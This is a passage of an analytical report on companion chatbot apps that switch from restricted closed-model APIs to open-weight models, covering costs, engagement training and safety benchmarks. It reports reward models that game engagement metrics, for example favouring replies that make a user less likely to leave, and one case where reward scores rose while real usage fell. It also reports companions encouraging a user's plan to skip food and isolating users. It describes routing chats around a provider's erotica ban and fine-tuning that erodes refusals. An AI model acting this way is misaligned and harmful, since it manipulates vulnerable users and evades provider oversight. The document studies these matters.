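Character.AI changed models on a larger scale than any of these apps, but it had been using its own models, so it was not leaving because of a provider's policy. According to Futurism, it began moving away from its own models after a $2.7 billion deal in 2024 in which Google rehired its founders. The new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in 2025 that the company had given up the founders' goal of building artificial general intelligence and was relying more than ever on open models. He said that this had brought "clarity and focus" to its work on entertainment.

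The circumstances suggest that Character.AI switched to save money, though Anand did not present it that way. Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, and the company had always struggled to earn revenue and had just lost the researchers who led that work. Futurism also suggested that the company might be saving money.

The company did not loosen its rules when it changed models. It was sued in October 2024 over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and it issued several safety updates in response to legal action and press reports. Futurism noted that experts still rated the app unsafe for minors, so the updates may not have achieved much. But the pressure to restrict the app came from courts and journalists, and it continued whichever model the company used.

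The table sorts the cases by what the operator did and why.

| Case | What the operator did | Classification | Were a provider's restrictions the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Replaced OpenAI as main provider; used AI21's model for subscribers and GPT-J for free players | Left under pressure | Probably the main one; cost may have contributed |
| AI Dungeon, from 2023 | Used ChatGPT for Safe and Moderate, other models for Mature | Returned in part | Very likely the reason for keeping ChatGPT off Mature |
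| Project December, 2021 | Lost GPT-3 after refusing OpenAI's terms | Forced out | Yes |
| Chub, 2023 | Launched its chat service on Llama 2 | Never on a restricted API | No; a rival app's rules prompted the founder |
| Character.AI, from 2024 | Shifted from its own models to open-weight ones | Moved for focus, probably also cost | No |
| Small erotic apps on ChatGPT, 2023 | Kept using OpenAI's models and evaded enforcement | Stayed | The rules got in their way but had not made them leave |

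A list like this can't support a reliable estimate of the migration rate. Operators that leave a provider in anger make news, as do apps with shocking content, but operators that edit a few character cards to comply with a new policy and stay do not. Press reports will therefore make departures look more common than they are. They will also miss unannounced ones, such as an app moving its explicit chats to another model.

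### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture. It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, an intermediary that serves both individual users and developers. The records showed when someone made a request, which model answered and how long the texts were, but the researchers did not see the texts.

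To learn what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and replies, taken from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier used at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to assign it to a category in a standard Google list. The researchers then combined several categories, including role-playing games, adult content and some kinds of creative dialogue, into one called role-play. The labels cover May to November 2025.

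Role-play made up about 52% of all the tokens that open-weight models handled, compared with 15 to 20% for programming. Closed models, meaning those available only through an API, saw their share of role-play tokens fall from about 70% in May to 42% by the end of the period.

| Share of role-play tokens on OpenRouter | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight models from outside China | 22% | 43% |
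| Chinese open-weight models | 8% | about 15% (the remainder) |

The last figure comes from subtracting the other two from 100, and it conflicts with the caption of the study's own chart. According to the caption, Chinese and other open-weight models had roughly equal shares of role-play traffic by late 2025, but the numbers in the text give open-weight models from outside China almost three times the share of Chinese ones. Either the caption or the numbers are wrong. Correcting the error might not change the finding that closed models declined, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact percentages.

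Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models do well in role-play because content filters often constrain them less. That is a reasonable guess, and some of their other figures fit it. On OpenRouter, programming and technology accounted for more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, and role-play for a very small share. Role-play and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models. But the study doesn't test this explanation, and there are others.

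Price is the most obvious alternative explanation to restrictions. The study put the effective price of a popular DeepSeek model at about $0.39 per million tokens and that of Claude Sonnet 4 at about $1.94, five times as much. That difference would matter to a companion app with long prompts. Across all models and uses, price was only weakly related to use, and a model that was 10% cheaper had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But that figure combines programmers, who will pay a lot for code that works, with people chatting for fun. The researchers count role-play among the cheap, high-volume uses in which open models have gained an advantage.

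New models are another explanation. Use of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong ones, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed higher afterwards. No major provider is known to have tightened its rules on companions between May and November 2025, and Anthropic's 2025 revision mostly concerned other subjects. Unchanged rules can't by themselves explain why traffic moved in those particular months. They could still have contributed if operators had long been unhappy with them and moved once good alternatives became available. In that case, both the restrictions and the new models would have been necessary causes.

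A falling share doesn't prove that any operator left closed models. If closed models handled 70 of 100 units of role-play in May, and the total grew to 167 by November with open-weight models taking all the growth, closed models would still handle 70 units but their share would fall to 42%. Every existing operator could have kept using the same models while new ones started on open models, as Chub did. The study reports shares of role-play traffic by type of model and doesn't follow individual apps from one model to another.

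The labels come from customers who accepted a discount for sharing data. These customers probably care more about price than others do, and people with explicit or very private chats have good reason not to share. In a companion app, the prompt typically opens with the character card, so the 1,000-character limit may have meant that the classifier read a description of the captain and never reached what the woman wrote to him. If his card described him as a counsellor, the classifier could have labelled the conversation as health.

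The same limit makes it hard to say how much of the role-play was sexual. Only 15.4% of role-play tokens carried the adult label, while nearly 60% fell under role-playing games. Some of those games could have turned sexual after the opening, which was the only part the classifier would have covered. The low adult share is therefore weak evidence that bans on erotica affect only a fairly small part of the traffic.

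OpenRouter also sees only part of the market. Its data leaves out operators that rent models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run open-weight models on their own machines. If a large companion app left OpenRouter to host a model itself, the recorded share of open-weight models would fall even though the app had moved towards them. Aubakirova and colleagues say that their results are indicative and come from a single platform.

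The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter earns money when developers use many models instead of one, which the study recommends. Andreessen Horowitz invested in Character.AI, which now depends on open models. An independent group with the same records might have been slower to cite lighter filters as a reason, though this doesn't mean the numbers are wrong.

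### How to find out whether restrictions were the cause

A provider's policy change takes effect on a specific date and affects some apps much more than others, so a researcher could compare apps that the new rule restricts, such as those selling explicit role-play, with apps that it doesn't, such as fantasy games without sexual content. Both groups should use the same provider's model and send it similar amounts of text. The researcher would then track the share of each app's traffic going to that provider before and after the change.

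Say that both groups sent 80% of their traffic to the provider beforehand. Six months after the new rule, the explicit apps send 40% and the fantasy games 65%. The explicit apps have dropped by 40 percentage points, but the games have dropped by 15 without being subject to the rule, presumably because cheaper models came out. The estimate of the rule's effect is the difference between the two drops:

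(80 − 40) − (80 − 65) = 25 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it relies on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if the provider had not changed its policy. One can check whether their trends were parallel in the months before the change. The assumption would fail if, say, someone released an open model made for erotica in the same month, since that would attract only one of the groups. If the explicit apps left a second provider just as fast, even though its rules had not changed, the new model was probably the reason.

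Operators may leave when a provider announces a rule, before it takes effect, so the period before the change has to end at the announcement. Operators of the fantasy games might also leave because they fear being restricted next, which would make the two groups look more alike and the estimate too low.

An app with content settings allows an even closer comparison, because the same operator runs all the traffic. If AI Dungeon had moved its Mature stories from a provider just after a new rule but left its Safe stories there, the rule would be a convincing explanation. If it had moved both together, price or quality would be a more likely reason.

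An intermediary such as OpenRouter is well placed to do this work. Its logs already contain the time and model for every request, and its study followed groups of users from month to month to see which models they kept using. It could follow companion apps in the same way, with their consent, and count newly launched apps separately from those that switched. After 20 November 2026 it would have to allow for OpenAI's new approval requirement for intermediaries, because a drop in OpenAI's share on such a service could just mean that apps had started to rent from OpenAI directly.

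In its 2025 code of conduct for Azure, Microsoft dropped the ban on platonic companions but kept the one on romantic chatbots. This change could be used to test whether the old ban kept platonic companions off Azure. If it did, some of them should have arrived after the change, while the romantic ones stayed away. The test would probably understate the ban's effect, because an operator that has already built its app around another model has little reason to come back after the ban is lifted.

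## What does it take to replace a frontier model?

The argument's second premise, that an operator can replace the model it rents, usually holds for text chat. The replacement often costs a fraction as much as a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day. Connecting it may take an afternoon, and most of the remaining work is making the characters sound like themselves again. Training a model takes far more money, data and staff.

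### Five ways to replace it

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a small team that already has a working app.

| Option | Work | Delay | Running cost | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider's API | Change a few settings, retest the character cards | Days | Per token | Little, since the new provider has its own rules |
| Hosted open-weight model | The same | Days | Per token, often low | A choice of hosts for the same model |
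| Self-hosted open-weight model | Rent machines, run them day and night | Weeks to months | Per hour of hardware, plus engineers | Filters, updates and the weights themselves |
| Fine-tuning on the app's own chats | Collect and clean the chats, train, test | A month or more per version | Training and annotation, on top of hosting | The model's habits and style |
| Training from scratch | Everything | A year or more | The highest | The design and all the training data |

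Switching to another provider's API takes the least work. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, sells a role-play model called M2-her, which developers can call with OpenAI's own software library. An operator that already uses the library changes the web address, the account key and the model's name, but leaves the captain's character card in the same place.

A character card written around the quirks of the old model may need rewriting for the new one. An instruction that stopped one model from lecturing might make another curt. MiniMax's M2-her accepts sample messages, according to LLMBase's *MiniMax M2-her*, so the operator can show it how the character talks. But MiniMax can change its prices or rules, like any other provider.

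With a hosted open-weight model, another company runs the model and charges per token. If that host bans erotica, the operator can move the same model to a different host, and the app's characters will sound the same. Operators also have many models to choose from. By late 2025, no single open-weight model handled more than 25% of the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter, and MiniMax's models had gone from no use to substantial use within three months. Aubakirova and colleagues see this as a sign that switching is easy.

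An operator that hosts the model itself rents graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run language models, and decides when the model changes. Because it has the weights, it can also weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the model. But it has to keep the service running when many users chat at once. ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* describes how Character.AI grew from 300 to over 30,000 replies a second in 18 months, which took custom model designs and a lot of work on GPU memory.

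Smaller apps can use some of the same methods. Quantisation stores a model's weights with less precision, so the model uses less memory and runs faster. TechIntelPro reported a 56% gain in throughput when Chai switched to four-bit weights. Caching stores a model's computations on text it has already processed so that they can be reused, which suits companion apps because each prompt mostly repeats the last one. Character.AI reported that it could reuse stored computations for 95% of queries.

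Fine-tuning changes a companion character's habits in ways that a character card often can't. Character.AI built software to fine-tune DeepSeek V3 and similar open models, according to Robo Rhythms' *C.AI’s DeepSqueak Feels Like Progress, but Not for Everyone*. An operator leaving a restricted provider may have to wait before doing the same, because provider bans on training with model outputs cover the character's old replies. An operator that obeys those bans has to collect new chats on the replacement model first.

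An app could also buy companion chats. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Its privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts as part of a sale, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The buyer could get a very large collection of chats, but might not be allowed to train on them.

Training from scratch gives an operator the most control, but a small operator that objects to a provider's usage policy is unlikely to succeed at it, since even Character.AI gave it up. Character.AI had its own family of models, called Kaiju, and Ellis (2025) lists versions with 13 billion and 34 billion parameters. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes how the company designed them to use little memory. After the deal with Google, interim chief executive Dominic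 Perella said the company had largely stopped trying to compete with better-funded developers, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*.

### Training a model for engagement

Chai Research, which develops the Chai app, published an unusually detailed account of how it did this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company started with GPT-J, the open-weight model that Latitude also used, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. It then trained a second, much smaller model to predict which replies would keep users engaged.

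To train the small model, the researchers needed examples of engaging and dull replies. Paying people to label them would have been slow, so they inferred the labels from the behaviour of Chai's users. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. One rule labelled a reply engaging if the user sent a certain number of further messages. Another labelled it engaging unless the user pressed the button to get a different reply. The researchers also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

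From these labels, the small model learned to estimate a score for any reply:

score = probability that the reply is engaging, given the conversation so far

Such a model is called a reward model. For each message, GPT-J generated four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the woman tells the captain that she is going to bed. One candidate reply is a simple goodnight, which scores 0.41. Another is a question about what she plans to say to her boss tomorrow, which scores 0.78, so she gets the question. The reward model will score such questions higher if they tended to get another message in the training data, even if nobody at the company decided that the captain should make it harder to leave.

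To test the method, the researchers randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without the reward model. They tracked conversation length, measured in user messages, over the next 12 hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. The most promising versions went through a second test with new users, in groups of at least 10,000, who kept the same version for 30 days. One of these longer tests compared three reward models with none:

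| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 out of 1,000 new users would normally chat on day 30, a 30% improvement means that 130 do.

Of the three reward models, the one that produced the longest conversations did the least to bring users back. Avoiding replies that users disliked improved retention twice as much, although it barely lengthened conversations.

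The paper reads like a draft in places. Some results are still written as "X%", and the abstract claims gains in conversation length of up to 70%, while the highest figure in the tables is 51%. The comparison between the three reward models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because the models ran side by side.

Training the reward model on ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many parameters added five. The larger gain from data favours apps that already have a lot of users. Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four also made conversations about 14% longer, but each doubling of the candidates doubled the compute needed to generate them, and Chai stayed with four. When the researchers deliberately delayed replies, conversations became 3% shorter with a one-second delay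 and 6% shorter with a two-second delay.

The ranking happens outside the chatbot, so an operator could also rank replies from a rented model if it paid for the extra ones. Anthropic's ban on training with outputs would still apply, because the reward model is trained on the chatbot's replies.

On its website, CHAI dates its "first in-house" model, with six billion parameters, to February 2023. The paper, published in March, describes a fine-tuned GPT-J of the same size, so "in-house" probably meant fine-tuned.

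More recent projects train the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Annotators chose the more engaging reply from each pair, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices.

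The researchers found user behaviour too noisy to use as the main signal, but they did select training examples using whether a user replied within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, then accounted for much of the improvement in engagement.

Meta tested each new version for a week, typically on 10% of its traffic, against another 10% that kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

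The reward model trained on user traffic rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a usual 50 to 65%, but usage fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that scored well without interesting real people, and the new version used far too many emojis. Meta now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning. A small operator could easily make the same mistake and not notice, because it may have too few users to measure a 3% drop.

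MiniMax trains M2-her partly on how long users stay and which replies they regenerate. It considers session length a better guide to satisfaction than the number of messages. It also stops training early, because the model often starts to overfit on the second pass through the data and its replies become less varied.

Character.AI has also reported gains from fine-tuned open models. In its tests, users rated 60% more messages as positive, according to Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*, and engagement held up when the company released one of the models, PipSqueak, to millions of people. The company's own 60% figure is hard to compare with Meta's results because users can like more replies without using the app more.

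### What would a switch save?

Take an app with 100,000 people who use it every day and send 50 messages each. Assume that a prompt has 1,500 tokens, which is what the research template described earlier adds up to. A reply has 60 tokens, within the range of about 50 to 65 that Nie and colleagues report for Meta's characters. The app then handles 5 million messages a day, with 7.5 billion tokens of input and 0.3 billion of output. If prices are in dollars per million tokens, the daily cost is:

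7,500 × input price + 300 × output price

LLMBase lists M2-her at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so it would cost $2,610 a day ($2,250 for input and $360 for output).

The example uses the 2025 OpenRouter prices mentioned earlier, $1.94 for Claude Sonnet 4 as the frontier API and $0.39 for the DeepSeek model as the hosted open-weight model. These prices are averages over input and output and include caching discounts, so they apply to all 7.8 billion tokens. They are older than the M2-her price and reflect how OpenRouter's customers used each model, so a companion app might pay a different average.

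Estimating the cost of rented hardware takes more assumptions. The app gets 58 messages a second on average, and the example assumes three times as many, or 174, at the evening peak. If a server with eight GPUs can answer 20 messages a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, the operator needs nine servers, or 72 GPUs, and has to pay for them all day. The example also assumes a rent of $2.50 per GPU per hour and $30,000 a month for two engineers. These figures are illustrative, and throughput in particular varies a lot with the model and the caching.

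| Option | Cost for 30 days | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 through an API | $454,000 | $4.54 |
| DeepSeek model on a host | $91,000 | $0.91 |
| M2-her through MiniMax's API | $78,000 | $0.78 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on rented GPUs | $160,000 | $1.60 |
| 14-billion-parameter model on rented GPUs | $59,000 | $0.59 |

The last row assumes that a model a fifth of the size answers five times as many messages, so two servers are enough.

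Self-hosting the larger model costs more than paying a hosting company to run it because most of the operator's hardware is idle for much of the day. Three servers could handle the average load, but the operator needs nine for the evening peak. A hosting company with customers in many time zones can spread its load more evenly across the day. For an app of this size, self-hosting saves money only with a small model or much higher throughput.

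Self-hosting looks better if the operator wants to rank candidate replies as Chai did. Making four API calls for each message would raise the M2-her bill to about $313,000. An operator with its own machines can process the prompt once and generate four replies from it, which costs much less than four full calls.

Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month, according to Sacra. If the example app charged the same and had no other income, about 45% of its users would have to subscribe to cover the Claude bill, before app-store fees. With the DeepSeek model, about 9% would be enough. The app's operator would have a strong reason to leave Claude even if Anthropic allowed erotica.

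### How much worse is the replacement?

In late 2025, the most capable and reliable models were still closed, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. But a companion app needs only some of a frontier model's abilities. A user might want a character to remember her boss and say something kind or funny about him in two or three sentences, but she rarely asks it to prove a theorem.

Meta's chat model was only slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-4o in conversation, even though it was far behind in maths. Human judges preferred version 7 of the model to GPT-4o 46.2% of the time, up from 37.4% for version 3, where 50% would be a tie. On MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, version 7 scored 50.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.6%. Version 7 also scored lower than the Llama model it started from, which had scored 68.0% on MATH. On one programming test, the score fell from 86.0% for the Llama model to 66.6% for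 version 7.

That comparison dates from 2024, and both frontier and open-weight models have improved greatly since. Although Meta had annotators and engineers that a small operator doesn't have, it used a model that anyone could download.

MiniMax built a more recent test, Role-Play Bench, using 100 character settings each in Chinese and English. Models played both the character and the user for 100 turns, and an evaluation model checked the character's lines for mistakes such as mixing up who is who, breaking the rules of the story's world, repeating phrases or speaking for the user. MiniMax's own model, M2-her, came first overall and fifth for storytelling. MiniMax says the results challenge the idea that a model that reasons well will also play a character well. Because MiniMax wrote the test, chose the settings and sells M2-her, the ranking is weak evidence that M2-her is the best. The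 list of mistakes is more useful to an operator because it shows where a cheaper model is likely to fail.

Memory is one such place. If the woman has a sister called Anna and a boss called Anne, the app's database can find the right entries, but the model still has to keep the two apart. Otherwise it might ask how dinner with her boss went when she had dinner with her sister. MiniMax found that confusing who is who was among the more common failures.

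Most of the models MiniMax tested got noticeably worse in long conversations, after about turn 20. MiniMax also saw a sharp drop in real conversations around the same point, which it attributes to novelty wearing off. The decline in quality will affect an app built around long stories, but may hardly matter for one whose users chat briefly several times a day.

A slow model is a bigger problem in voice calls than in text chat. The app has to transcribe the caller's speech, generate a reply and turn that into speech, and a pause that is tolerable in text would be awkward on the phone. Operators may have to use a smaller model for calls, which makes mistakes more likely. Sacra lists voice calls among the features of Character.AI's paid tier, so paying users may be the ones who notice those mistakes.

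Users can also dislike a new model because it is different. MiniMax found that when it gave long-term users a new model, even a better one, the change in style often felt like a violation of the character they knew. Character.AI had this problem in 2026, when it replaced several models that users liked with a set called Pipsqueak 2. 404 Media used the word "lobotomized" in its headline. Users complained of repetitive conversations and overly dramatic descriptions, and the company released a temporary alternative called Pipsqueak 2 Yap, which got mixed feedback according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The first PipSqueak had done well in the company's tests, but average results can improve even if the users most attached to the old model are miserable.

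Switching models can rescue the business even if it makes the app worse and quite a few users leave. Suppose that 20% of the users in the cost example pay $9.99 a month, bringing in about $200,000. On Claude, the app loses $254,000 a month. If it moves to the DeepSeek model and loses a third of its users, including a third of the subscribers, it earns about $133,000, pays $61,000 for the model and has $72,000 left for everything else.

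### Routing

To route messages, an operator puts software in front of the models that sends each message to one of them. The rule can be as simple as a content setting, which AI Dungeon used to keep ChatGPT away from its Mature stories. Routing can also depend on a small classifier that reads each message, or on whether the user pays. Character.AI gives free users Pipsqueak and subscribers a stronger model called Deepsqueak, according to Robo Rhythms' *Deepsqueak vs Pipsqueak on Character AI. Is the Upgrade Worth It?*.

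The router sends the character card, memories and chat history along with each message. It sends the woman's complaints about her boss to Claude. When she starts to undress the captain, it switches the conversation to an open-weight model, which reads the same card and continues from the last line. She may notice that the captain's sentences are shorter or that he now calls her "darling".

Going back to Claude is harder. The next morning she asks the captain for advice about a job interview, and last night's scene is still in the history. If the app sends that history to Claude, Claude may refuse to answer, and Anthropic may count the request as a violation. To avoid this, the operator has to cut the scene or replace it with a harmless summary, and then the captain won't remember the night before.

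Routing is the cheapest form of migration to set up, since the operator can start with one hosted model and one rule. How much it saves after that depends on the share of messages it moves. If the example app sends only 15% of its messages to the DeepSeek model, its monthly bill falls from $454,000 to about $400,000. If it keeps Claude for the hardest 10% and sends everything else to DeepSeek, it pays about $128,000. An operator that built a router to get around a ban on erotica may therefore move its harmless conversations too, to save money.

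## Are users less safe on the replacement model?

Changing models can make an app's users safer or less safe, depending mostly on which model the operator leaves and which it picks. Recent tests don't show that open-weight models as a group are less safe than closed ones. Companion apps do badly when researchers test them as finished products, but those tests can't fully separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the app.

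### Ten models, the same characters

*CompanionSafe*, published in October 2026, comes closest to testing the choice an operator faces, because it keeps the characters and simulated users the same and changes only the model. Its 13 categories of harm include some that can come up with any chatbot, such as hate speech and self-harm, and others that are specific to relationships. "Manipulation" includes making the user feel guilty, "control" includes ordering them around, "disregard" means dismissing their feelings, and "infidelity" covers a companion that declares its love for somebody else.

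The researchers built 100 settings for each category, 1,300 in total. Each setting combined a simulated user, a companion character suited to that user, and a situation in which the companion might misbehave. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to push for one particular harm. The model under test received only the character card and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had shown the harmful behaviour, and the unsafe rate is the share of conversations in which it had. The researchers ran every setting separately at lengths of one, three, five and seven turns.

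| Model | Type | Unsafe rate, average of all lengths | One turn | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 3.8% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 6.7% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Closed | 22.2% | 9.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 36.5% | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | Closed | 40.6% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open-weight | 7.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
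| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open-weight | 8.0% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Open-weight | 11.5% | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 27.3% | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | 43.2% | 23.0% | 57.9% |

The closed models average 22.0% and the open-weight models 19.4%, a small difference compared with the range inside each group. Among the open-weight models, rates differ more by release year. The three from 2026 are all below 12%, and the two from 2025 are above 27%.

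If an operator moved its app from GPT-5.6 Luna to Qwen3-32B, the number of unsafe conversations would rise from 38 to 432 per 1,000, assuming conversations like those in the test. Moving from GPT-4o mini to MiMo V2.6 Pro, also a switch from a closed model to an open one, would reduce the number from 365 to 70. This second case is plausible because GPT-4o mini is a cheap model from 2024, and an operator that has written all its character cards around it may put off changing. Moving from GPT-5.6 Luna to MiMo V2.6 Pro would raise the number from 38 to 70, which is nearly double but still lower than on three of the five closed models.

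The evidence that open models are less safe was stronger a few years ago. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) found that closed models gave unsafe answers in 2% of cases and open ones in 27%. Even then, open models varied widely, from Llama 2, which gave no unsafe answers, to Dolly v2, which gave them in 69% of cases. Operators could also make some models safer just by adding an instruction to be safe, which cut the unsafe rate of Mistral's model from 46% to 10%.

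In two other recent tests, as in *CompanionSafe*, whether a model was open-weight or proprietary was a poor guide to its safety. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) sent companionship queries to five models and found inappropriate replies in 16% of conversations with GPT-4.1, 13.1% with Claude Sonnet 4, and between 10% and 14% with three open-weight models. With only about 100 conversations per model, these differences could be due to chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. The open-weight Kimi K2 had a failure rate similar to those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all above 30%. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4, so moving to the next model from the same provider can also make a large difference to users' safety.

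### What the percentages leave out

*CompanionSafe* used simulated users who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so its unsafe rates don't estimate how often real users come to harm. The rates also depend on how good the simulated users are at provoking it. On a smaller sample with three of the models, the overall unsafe rate was 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did. GPT-4o mini was the least safe companion in both cases, but the ranking of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash reversed. The large gaps in the table are therefore more reliable than the small ones.

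The judge was also a model, though it agreed closely with human annotators on 390 conversations. The averages are a bigger problem because they weight all 13 categories equally. GPT-5.6 Luna's 3.8% average includes a 27% rate for infidelity. A user may be upset if the captain confesses that he loves another woman, but few people would consider that as bad as the captain encouraging her to hurt herself. An operator would need to look at the categories that matter most for its users.

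The test conversations stopped at seven turns, but people may talk to a companion for months. Only about 16% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong had done so by the companion's first reply, so longer tests might well reveal more failures. The models also played their characters without fine-tuning for engagement, which an operator running its own model would probably add.

Another gap directly affects the fifth premise. *CompanionSafe* tested GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's safety training in place, and outsiders can't normally test a version without it. The results can therefore show that a move made users less safe than they were just before it, but not that the restriction was useless or harmful.

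### What role-play training does to safety

An operator that fine-tunes its new model can make it less safe without meaning to. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the trained versions refused 74.8% on average. Safety declined more in the versions trained to play more villainous characters.

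The size of the loss also depended on the starting model. In a comparison with ten characters, ordinary fine-tuning reduced refusals by 22 percentage points for Llama 3, 11 for Qwen2.5 and 6 for Gemma 2. The researchers then tried a method that finds the training examples most likely to weaken safety for a given character and keeps the model's answers to them close to its original ones. With this method, Llama 3 refused 92.5% of the requests instead of 76.4% and played its characters about as well. An operator can therefore keep most of the safety training if it wants to, but one that left a provider because of refusals has less reason to try.

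These models had only seven to nine billion parameters. The test used only openly harmful requests, and a model could refuse all of them and still answer badly when a lonely user asks the captain whether she still needs her friends. The study also trained its models for role-play rather than engagement, so its results don't show what happens when an operator trains on whether users keep chatting, as Chai did.

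Chai's own account is more favourable. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) reported that successive updates to the company's fine-tuned GPT-J model and its safety design made the platform significantly safer. But the company based its safety score on a dictionary of words about hate, self-harm, sex and violence, so the score can miss harmful replies that use none of those words.

### Companion apps as people actually meet them

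*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested finished products, including any prompts and filters their makers had added. The researchers, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the safety organisation FAR.AI, simulated 960 conversations of 20 turns with users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. A model checked each reply and flagged harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that things were hopeless or discouraging contact with other people. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five flags.

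| Product | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters used the same model, and their results differ by only 7.5 percentage points. A friendly character was hardly safer than a bully, which suggests that the cause is something all three share, such as the model or the company's instructions. Grok, which isn't a companion app, also did this badly, even though it recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations. On the study's measure of crisis referrals, the companion apps scored 5.4% and the general assistants 82.9%.

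This table is not a direct comparison of the models that apps leave and the ones they end up on, even though Character.AI now relies on open models. GPT-5.5 and Claude were not asked to play a jealous boyfriend who never breaks character. Liao and colleagues write that their data can't determine whether system prompts, training, product design or something else caused the failures. Their judge, GPT-5.4, was also made by the same company as one of the products it assessed.

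Comparing an app on its replacement model with the original provider's plain assistant can overstate how much less safe the app became when it moved. In a hypothetical example, 5% of conversations are unsafe on the provider's model used as a plain assistant, and 15% are unsafe when a companion app runs on that model. On the replacement model, the figures are 8% and 20%. The comparison gives a difference of 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%, but the app's own rate rose by only 5 points, from 15% to 20%. The other 10 points were there before the move. To get all four figures, a researcher would have to test both models with and without the same app, which none of the studies here does.

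In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika with nine simulated users who had conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. The conversations covered 25 risky scenarios, and a model labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were labelled harmful.

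Most of Replika's harmful replies were warm. About 91% of its replies were supportive or echoed the user. That is harmless when someone complains about her boss, but when a user announced a risky plan, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. After one simulated user with an eating disorder said she would skip food for a day, Replika promised to help her stick to the plan. It told another user, who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you," which Chai's dictionary probably would not have flagged.

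These percentages are shares of single replies, so they can't be compared with those in *CompanionSafe*, which are shares of whole conversations. Results also depend heavily on the test method. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies from Replika in their scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but Liao and colleagues put it among the worst products for users in suicidal crisis. Either result would be misleading on its own. Replika may have changed between the two tests, and Liao and colleagues counted more kinds of failure.

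Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used about 47,000 turns from real people. Some had donated their Character.AI and Replika chats, and another 110 talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks in an experiment. The researchers sorted replies into types, such as advice, questions and emotional support, and estimated how likely each system was to use each type when a user was distressed.

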